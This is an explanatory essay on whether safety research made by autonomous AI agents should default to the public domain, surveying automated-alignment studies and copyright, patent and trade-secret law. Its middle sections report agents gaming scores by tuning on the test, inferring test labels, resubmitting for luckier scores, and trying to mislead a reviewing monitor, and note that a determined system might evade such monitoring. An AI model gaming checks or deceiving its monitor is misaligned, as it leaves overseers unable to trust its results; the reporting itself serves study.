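# Should Safety Research Produced by Autonomous AI Systems Default to the Public Domain?

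## What would a public-domain default for AI-made safety research mean?

AI safety research involves making AI systems behave as people intend and finding out how far they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now do parts of it with little help, including reading earlier papers, proposing ways to train a model, running the experiments and writing up the results. Should everyone be free to see and use the research these systems produce unless someone gives a good reason to hold it back, or should whoever ran the system control it until they choose to release it?

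*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows the kind of research at stake. In the study, agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults in smaller language models. One fault was deception, meaning that a model under pressure states something false although it holds the right answer. Within two days, the agents found a training method that made a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, less deceptive. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

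Whoever runs such a system ends up with a method, the training code, and the training data, which the agents in this study built mostly from the target model's own answers. They also have a short paper on each idea, because each agent has to write one before training begins. They have the attempts that failed or came second as well. For each fault, the agents scored roughly 150 methods, and the main results are based on one.

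Chen and colleagues published a paper and put their code and benchmarks online. A company in the same position could use the method in its next product without disclosing it, publish the paper but keep the code private, or sell access to the data. Under a public-domain default, the work would enter the public domain if nobody made a case either way.

### What the rule would cover

An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little or no human direction during the work. People may still set the task beforehand, as they did in the deception study by choosing the faults and the benchmarks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes a scientific assistant, which works under close human direction, from an "AI Scientist", which forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them with a specified degree of autonomy. A language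 model does not qualify just because it writes a research paper.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. A default that covered only automated researchers would miss the intern's work. A reluctant company could also easily avoid the default by assigning a person to steer the system and declaring the result human-directed.

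The other half of the scope is safety-relevant output, which means any finding, evaluation, tool, dataset or negative result (a record that something did not work) that helps people make AI systems safer or judge how safe they are. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that human scientists rarely publish negative results, partly because writing them up takes time, while an AI system can do it quickly and at low cost. A rule for AI-made research could therefore cover negative results that open-science rules for people have mostly missed.

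A default rule fixes the outcome that holds unless someone gives a sufficient reason for another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, adopted the opposite of a public-domain default. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) declared most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. *What I'll be doing at MIRI* describes a research agenda that MIRI and the researcher, after discussing the policy, agreed was a reasonable exception.

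Defaults matter more as output grows, because they alone determine what happens to results that nobody has time to examine. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 proposed methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. MIRI's rule would keep unexamined results internal, while a public-domain rule would release them.

### Four questions inside "public domain"

In law, material is in the public domain when no one holds exclusive rights over it, so anyone may copy, change and use it. People who want research "in the public domain" usually want more than this, and the phrase combines four questions that can have different answers for the same research result.

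*Is the result disclosed?* Disclosure means making a result available to people outside the organisation that holds it, whatever its legal status. It can be partial. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what an AI researcher can release: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Each helps different people, since a bare insight is of little use to someone who cannot program. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure to reconcile transparency with concerns about dangerous information and commercial confidentiality.

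Research can be published without being free of exclusive rights. A company can publish a method and hold a patent on it, so that readers can learn from the paper but need permission to use the method. Research can also be free of copyright but unavailable to outsiders, for example because it sits on a company's private server. This is a real possibility for AI-made work, because copyright in some countries requires a human author. A default that dealt only with legal rights might then change nothing, because nobody outside the company would have the text to copy.

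*Can outsiders use it in practice?* Each attempt on the small models in the deception study took about half an hour of training on one high-end chip, which many university groups could afford. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. A reader with all the examples still could not repeat the work without that early version. An owner can sometimes meet this need without releasing anything, through structured access, which lets approved people use a result or tool under conditions. Tomašev and colleagues describe one form, in which an institution keeps its data inside secure hardware and an outside AI system sends a query and receives only a summary.

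A public-domain default would be weak without a deadline, because an owner could comply after the method had gone out of date. *On closed door AI safety research*, an essay on unpublished work at the large AI companies, cites a Financial Times report of April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. MIRI contemplated "potentially very long delays". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of that proposal, would let the public see almost all frontier AI research immediately.

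The table sets the public domain beside three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it is | What outsiders may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | No one holds exclusive rights | Copy, change and use the material for any purpose, once they have a copy | A report that US federal employees write as part of their jobs, which has no copyright in the United States |
| Open licence | The owner keeps copyright and gives everyone permission in advance, often on conditions such as naming the author | Copy, change and use the material within those conditions | Petri, the open-source auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to test their models |
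| Open access | Readers get the work free online; copyright and patents may remain in place | Read it; further use depends on the licence | A preprint whose authors keep their copyright and only let a server distribute it |
| Trade secrecy | The law protects valuable information because its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret | Nothing, unless they work it out independently or the holder agrees | An unpublished training algorithm that gives a company an edge over its competitors |

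### Who gains from a release

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for reducing deception fits this description, since any number of companies can train with it at once. An unpublished method could serve just as many companies, but its owner can stop them from using it.

Some safety results are dual-use, meaning that they help protect people but also help someone cause harm or build more capable AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the standard example of a safety result that helped make AI more capable. Researchers meant it as an alignment technique, but *On closed door AI safety research* recounts how it made chatbots possible and how the profits from them paid for more capability research.

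How much a release changes depends on counterfactual availability, which is how likely others are to obtain a result if its holder does not release it. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the case of a would-be attacker, who might discover the knowledge independently or get it from other attackers. They do not accept the familiar excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", which is close to asking what the default should be.

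Automated research may raise counterfactual availability. Chen and colleagues' agents used the same basic technique in 98% of the methods they proposed for one of the ten faults, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Tomašev and colleagues expect AI scientists built on similar models to follow the same research paths. If so, a rival or attacker with a comparable system has a fair chance of finding what the first company is hiding.

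### Who could be bound, and what could override the rule

Companies could commit themselves to a public-domain default. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on the leading AI companies to agree to share safety research. Ten months later OpenAI promised continued openness about how far AI was speeding up its own research, "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". A voluntary default will tend to include a clause like this, which lets the company itself decide what to withhold.

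Funders can act more directly, because they can write conditions into a grant. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a global fund for research outside the leading companies. Such a fund, or a public research agency, could require its grantees to release whatever their AI systems find. It could not impose that requirement on work that companies pay for themselves.

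Governments could bind companies by statute or each other by treaty. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes a treaty under which the United States and China could each verify what the other's data centres are doing. Its "total research transparency" covers far more than safety work. The summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists architectures and training methods as well as alignment techniques. The plan would still withhold the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

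Any workable default would also need exceptions for dangerous research, for datasets that would compromise the privacy of people whose records they contain, and for held-out tests. A held-out test is evaluation material kept from the system under development so that its score remains meaningful. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each fault from their agents for this reason.

The most important exception would be for commercial loss. Letting companies withhold results to protect their competitive position would exempt the most valuable results, but refusing would take from companies something they paid to produce. The drafters would also have to say who judges the reasons for withholding a result (the holder, a funder, or an outside panel) and whether the result stays private until a decision is made.

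### The case for the default and the case against it

Supporters point out that a safety method protects people only where someone applies it. If a company keeps one to itself, competitors build more powerful models without it, and other researchers spend money and computing power rediscovering it. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, only a small fraction of the people able to do alignment research have access to the latest models and evidence. Openness would let the rest contribute and check companies' safety claims. Officials trying to regulate these companies must now rely on the companies' own experts.

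The burden of proof currently falls on those outsiders. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how its author, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had to justify in advance why each piece of information METR wanted to publish bore on the risk of misalignment. That left no room to discover problems nobody had thought to ask about. A public-domain default would move the burden to the company. Since automated researchers write up their work as they go, the old defence that publication takes too much time is much weaker.

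Opponents answer that publication is irreversible, whereas a withheld result can still be released later. MIRI argued that many insights from alignment work are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and that the proof may take years because nobody can foresee what a given idea will lead to. Some of MIRI's other reasons for secrecy concerned human researchers, who reported thinking more freely in private, but this one applies equally to an AI system's findings. A system that produces hundreds of findings in a few days also leaves people less time to look for the dangerous ones. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* adds that new techniques might make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, excessively dangerous.

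They also doubt that the research would continue on the same scale. A company that had to give away its safety results might spend less on safety research or relabel it as capability research. *On closed door AI safety research* acknowledges this risk, though it argues for more openness. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* acknowledges that companies might also avoid studies likely to embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they could not hide the results. On this view, a public-domain default could reduce the amount of safety research and skew it in companies' favour.

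## What safety research can AI systems do on their own, and what is released?

A public-domain default could release only what automated researchers produce. Two studies from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe this output in some detail. They date from April and August 2026, and both came at least partly from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

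In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). People will face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small open model labelled training examples, making some mistakes, and a model about eight times its size learned from the labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

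Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 75%, it scores 0.75.

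Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of its authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and the agents shared findings and code. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times the human result.

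The 0.97 score probably overstates how well the agents' methods work. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. On datasets they had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 for mathematics and made the student worse at code.

The researchers then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The idea improved performance by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method poorly. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents worked with.

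The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test items by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found them.

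### Ten faults in small models

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, used a more controlled procedure. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to earlier methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read the guide and the leaderboard, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing the training objective, data and settings. The system froze this paper before any results came in so that the agent could not change its account to fit them.

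Next, a monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checked that the code did what the paper described. The agent then trained the target model, and a separate program scored it without showing the agent any test questions. The agent posted the result to a shared forum and began its next attempt in a fresh session.

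The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero overall. The table gives the best result Chen and colleagues report for each fault.

| Fault | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
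|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something false under pressure although it holds the right answer | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
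| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On the held-out tests, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used those scores to pick one method per fault for two further checks. The first was an audit with Petri, in which an AI model invents new scenarios and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. The second check found that the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

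The evidence that these methods leave a model's other abilities intact is weaker. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following, but they tested instruction-following with only 200 questions, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company would want to measure this loss more precisely before using the methods in a product.

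### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. People submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it is inflated by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, but someone who had seen that result might have fixed the problem with a small adjustment.

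The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, six researchers' proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

Cost is the agents' clearest advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, excluding the cost of the chips, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working on one fault for the full 48 hours would use less than $1,000 in model fees.

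Human ideas did not help the agents much either. The 30 runs that started from a human idea had similar results to the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference, although varied starting points had helped in April. One possible reason is that the August agents all read a literature survey first.

### A trial on a production model

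One trial tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

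This is a much stronger result than the half-point gain in April, but Sonnet 5 was tuning its data against the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's own training has to address many problems besides those ten faults. No one tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that models go through before release. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but its announcement gives no figures for that procedure, so readers cannot check the claim.

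### How often the agents cheated

After the August runs, Claude Opus 4.8 read the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the fault it addressed, and none became a reported result.

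The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor was the same model as the agents and relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined system might. Even the low rate matters to anyone receiving a large release of AI-made research, because without the monitor's verdicts they would not know which 39 methods to discount.

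### What Anthropic released

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Full text, free to read | Full text, free to read |
| Software | Research sandbox, automated researcher, dashboard and baseline methods, under the MIT licence | The harness that runs the agents, which Anthropic calls open source without naming a licence |
| Data and tests | Chat, mathematics and coding datasets | Benchmarks |
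| Agents' methods | Pseudocode for five, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93 | Example papers in an appendix |
| Not mentioned among the released items | The agents' full logs | The rest of the 1,601 short papers, the agents' transcripts, the 2,400 examples from the production trial, the early Opus 4.8 |

SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the code repository, lists the April code under the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice, so the code is openly licensed but not in the public domain. Running it also requires an access key for Anthropic's models. Open-source licences differ in their conditions, for example on patents, so a company planning to build on the August harness would need to know which one applies.

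The missing logs may be the greatest loss, because they contain the negative results. Wen and colleagues expect such records to help other researchers avoid repeating failures and to help train future agents. But the published account of their study describes only a handful of tricks and five successful methods, none of which has the headline score of 0.97.

In both studies, the agents' experiments on small models that anyone can download were released with code and tests, while their experiments on Claude itself were described in a few paragraphs. The public also received only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research as a whole. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining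 that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them rested on redacted material.

### How much everyday research agents complete unaided

Anthropic's studies gave agents carefully prepared problems. OpenAI has published estimates for the ordinary tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from the company's November report:

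| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase in the success rate does not measure ability alone. If they learned to delegate tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model. In October, the median researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and that of a researcher at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000.

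These figures cover research of every kind. OpenAI reported that work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area it tracked. It linked the growth to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Those explanations don't show how much of the added work agents did alone.

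Most of this work also falls short of what an automated researcher does. In its September report, OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Research without a reliable score

The agents did best on tasks where a numerical score measured their progress. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of work "number-go-up". He contrasts it with normal science, where people judge whether an experiment is informative or a hypothesis fits the data, and with conceptual research, where they mostly have to think the question through. Some alignment research is conceptual, and people have often failed to agree on what counts as progress in conceptual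 work. An AI system could produce a lot of this work without anyone being able to tell whether it was right.

METR tested models on tasks of this sort for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same update found that performance on tasks with checkable answers was still improving exponentially.

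A score can also mislead. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact, an organisation whose alignment team runs automated research and analyses the logs. It warns that the scores agents try to raise often fail to reflect what the task was meant to achieve. Chen and colleagues add that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing a fix for one of these takes far longer than half an hour, so an automated researcher could try far fewer ideas.

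These limits may not last. Carlsmith expects automated experiments to help people develop better ways of judging conceptual work. Anthropic hopes that better methods for learning from a weak teacher could eventually train agents to assess research that has no clear score.

For now, people write the tests the agents depend on, and Wen and colleagues expect writing these tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. A rule that applied only to AI-made work would not cover them, so a company could release hundreds of its agents' methods and withhold the benchmarks that show which ones work.

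## Does the law already leave AI-made research unowned?

A company may have no copyright or patent in research its AI agents produced. US law gives no copyright in text that an AI system wrote without human creative input, and no patent on an invention that no person conceived. But the company can still keep the research on its own servers, where trade secret law protects it.

### Copyright

In the leading US case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in an image generated by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office refused because it registers only works by human authors. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, did the same in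 March 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case.

Thaler also argued that the picture was a "work made for hire", the category that lets an employer own what its employees create. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Human Authorship Is Required*, the court answered that no copyright existed to transfer to Thaler, even if he counted as the machine's employer. An AI company therefore cannot claim its agents' papers by arguing that the agents are its employees.

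The ruling is narrow. It relied on Thaler's statement to the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture "without any creative contribution from a human actor", as Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act* explains. Thaler later argued that he should own the copyright because he had built and used the machine, but the court held that he had waived that argument. It therefore did not decide whether a person who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of its output, which Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls the crucial question. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the human-author rule to have little practical effect, since applicants can name the person who operated the AI as the author. The Supreme Court could take up the issue in a later case.

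A second case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, may show how much human input copyright requires. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to produce an image with the AI system Midjourney, and the Copyright Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen compares the AI to a camera, while the Office says copyright covers only what a human expressed. In a January 2026 brief, *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government argued that the machine-made image was not copyrightable and that Allen had only "modestly revised" it afterwards. The case was still before a federal court in Colorado in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

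The researchers who ran the August study of ten faults had less influence over the wording of their agents' papers than Allen had over his picture. They chose the faults and the benchmarks but left the writing to the agents. If 600 prompts do not make Allen an author, those choices are very unlikely to make the researchers authors. A victory for Allen would not settle whether they are authors either, because he kept prompting until he liked the output.

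Copyright in a paper does not cover its findings, even when the author is human. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, methods of operation and discoveries, so anyone who reads about a training method may describe it in their own words without infringing copyright. Copyright matters more for code, datasets and test questions, because other researchers usually want exact copies of these.

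Whether anyone holds copyright also matters for open licences. The MIT licence on Anthropic's April code requires users to keep the copyright notice, a condition that depends on someone holding copyright in the code. Users in the United States could probably ignore the condition for any part that an agent wrote alone, but they would rarely know which parts those were.

In the United Kingdom, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. A government consultation in 2024 proposed abolishing this protection. While it stands, a company could own a dataset in Britain that nobody owns in the United States, so a public-domain default meant to work in both countries would need the company to waive its rights explicitly.

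### Patents

A patent can cover a training method, which copyright cannot. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* reaffirms that only people can be inventors and tells examiners to reject applications that list an AI system as an inventor.

The test for inventorship is conception, which requires a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea must be a specific solution, "not just a general goal or research plan", and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

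Asking an AI system to solve a problem does not meet this test. In the August study, the researchers gave the agents the goal of making a model less deceptive, and the agents worked out the training objective and the data. On the usual reading, no researcher conceived those methods. The runs that began with a human idea are harder to classify. A person who specified the whole method could be its inventor even if an agent wrote all the code and ran every experiment, but someone who only suggested a promising direction probably could not.

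In practice, a company might still get a patent. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Its guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and says they may "generate ideas" but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. It does not explain what happens when the AI supplies the complete solution and a person only recognises its value. A company could name the employee who ran the agents as the inventor, and this might be questioned only if a competitor later challenged the patent.

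The UK Supreme Court took a similar position in December 2023, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents*. Thaler had sought patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. The court held that an inventor must be a person and that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to patents on what it produced. It added that the outcome might have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

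Some countries have been more accommodating. South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves protection. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an inventor must be human, but it accepted an application in which Thaler named himself as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

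The USPTO will not let a US patent application keep the date of an earlier foreign application that lists an AI as the sole inventor. Applicants can normally keep that date, which protects them against anything published between the two filings. If the foreign application also lists a person, the US application must name only the person.

### Trade secrets and contracts

US federal law protects technical and scientific information as a trade secret if its owner guards it and it has economic value because others do not know it. The definition does not require an author or an inventor. An agent's logs, failed methods, datasets and test questions can qualify. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

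Trade secret protection does not stop a rival from using the same method if it finds that method independently. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that information cannot be a trade secret if it is already known or "readily ascertainable". Cheap automated research could make this second limit more important. The August agents searched at low cost and, for one fault, used the same basic technique in nearly every method. A competitor accused of stealing such a method could argue that any company with similar agents would soon have found it.

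But someone has to see the information to make that argument. According to Katyal, most organisations simply assert that their software is a trade secret, and outsiders cannot test the claim without disclosure. In one example, a breathalyser's supposedly proprietary code turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably did not qualify as trade secrets.

A company can also use contracts to control data in which no one holds copyright. For example, it can lend a dataset to a university on condition that nobody copies it. But the condition binds only those who agree to it, and if the dataset leaks, the company cannot use copyright to pursue people who copy it later. The lack of copyright could therefore make a cautious company less willing to share AI-made work, even with researchers it trusts.

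Removing copyright and patents from fully autonomous research in the United States would achieve little, because the company probably has neither. To have much effect, a public-domain default would have to require disclosure. Opponents could then object that it destroys trade secrets, which courts treat as a form of property, but not that it takes away copyrights and patents.

### Would patents make companies more open?

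Tomašev and colleagues argue that denying patents to AI-made discoveries could lead to more secrecy. A patent gives an inventor temporary exclusivity in exchange for publishing how the invention works. If AI-made discoveries cannot qualify, some will enter the public domain, but wealthy companies may keep others as trade secrets, and the public would lose the disclosure a patent would have required. Tomašev and colleagues also fear that companies would leave promising ideas untested because they could not recover the cost.

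Under one proposal, lawmakers could count defining a problem, setting constraints and steering an AI system as a form of inventorship. This would give companies a reason to publish, but it would also give them exclusive rights over methods that anyone can now use freely once they are disclosed.

The argument is strongest for medicines. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, much of it spent on clinical trials. A company that cannot stop competitors from copying the drug has little reason to pay for those trials.

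Most of the safety methods described so far cost far less to test, at least on small models. Testing on a production model costs more, especially if the company has to repeat a long training run, but it needs to test its own products anyway. The cost of testing is therefore only a weak argument for patents on safety methods.

The secrecy half of the argument assumes that companies would have patented these methods if they could. AI companies seem to do this rarely, although that impression is based on how the field publishes its work, not on a count of patent filings. They have practical reasons to avoid it. A training method leaves few obvious traces in a finished model, so a patent holder would struggle to find out who was using it. The USPTO also publishes most applications 18 months after filing, when competitors may have already moved on to other methods.

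A company that wants to keep a training method from its rivals would thus usually choose secrecy, and allowing patents on AI-made methods would probably not change that. Allowing them might matter more for a product that customers can inspect, such as a commercial tool for monitoring agents, because the seller cannot easily keep its workings secret.

There is also a case for limiting secrecy directly. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that trade secrecy benefits society only when innovators could not recover their investment after disclosure because others could use the work for free. In other cases, disclosure saves competitors from repeating the work and helps people build on it. By this standard, a company has a weak claim to keep secret a method its agents found for a few hundred dollars, but a stronger one for a dataset it spent millions developing and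 testing.

### The terms of the Genesis Mission

The US government has had to consider who gets the rights to AI-run research that it funds. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) ordered the Department of Energy to build a platform on which AI agents would test hypotheses and automate research. The order also required the department to set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization", including for innovations from AI-directed experiments, but left the content of those policies to the department.

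Sokhansanj and Arnold point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025) that an executive order cannot create new legal authority. The White House therefore could not use one to make an AI system an author or inventor. The Department of Energy has instead addressed ownership through contracts. The Genesis Mission's first-year cohort had reached 297 projects by October 2026, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

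The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) use the term "AI artifact" for a broad range of material, including datasets, code, prompts, outputs and evaluation suites. Under the model terms for working with a national laboratory:

- Each party owns the artifacts it develops alone, and the parties share ownership of those they develop together.
- Either party can mark its artifacts as protected data, which keeps them confidential for five years.
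- The company or university receiving the money may keep patents on its inventions, while the government gets a free licence to use them.

These terms settle ownership between the parties. They cannot create a copyright enforceable against anyone else if no human wrote the work. The patent terms are also written for human inventors, since one deadline for reporting an invention starts when "the inventor" describes it in writing. They include no rule for whose description would start that deadline if an agent made the invention alone.

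The programme already makes openness a weak default. Applicants must say which software, datasets and models they will release under an open-source licence, and give a specific justification for any departure from the standard definition of open source. But under the same instructions, they must also consider business confidentiality, intellectual property and US competitiveness, so a company should have little trouble justifying a departure.

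The terms for national laboratories and their subcontractors offer two options. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) contains an open clause, which encourages recipients to publish, and a proprietary clause, which normally allows up to five years of protection before the government may release any data it has received. Unlike ordinary trade secrecy, this protection expires, but five years is a long time in AI research.

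The proprietary clause also restricts foreign access. For two years after a project ends, a recipient needs the department's approval to license its results to a foreign-controlled company. The recipient does not need that approval to give everyone a free licence or place the work in the public domain. Other provisions still apply, including export controls and the model data agreement's requirement for a safety assessment before releasing models or datasets that could enable serious harm.

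### An AI-written evaluation suite

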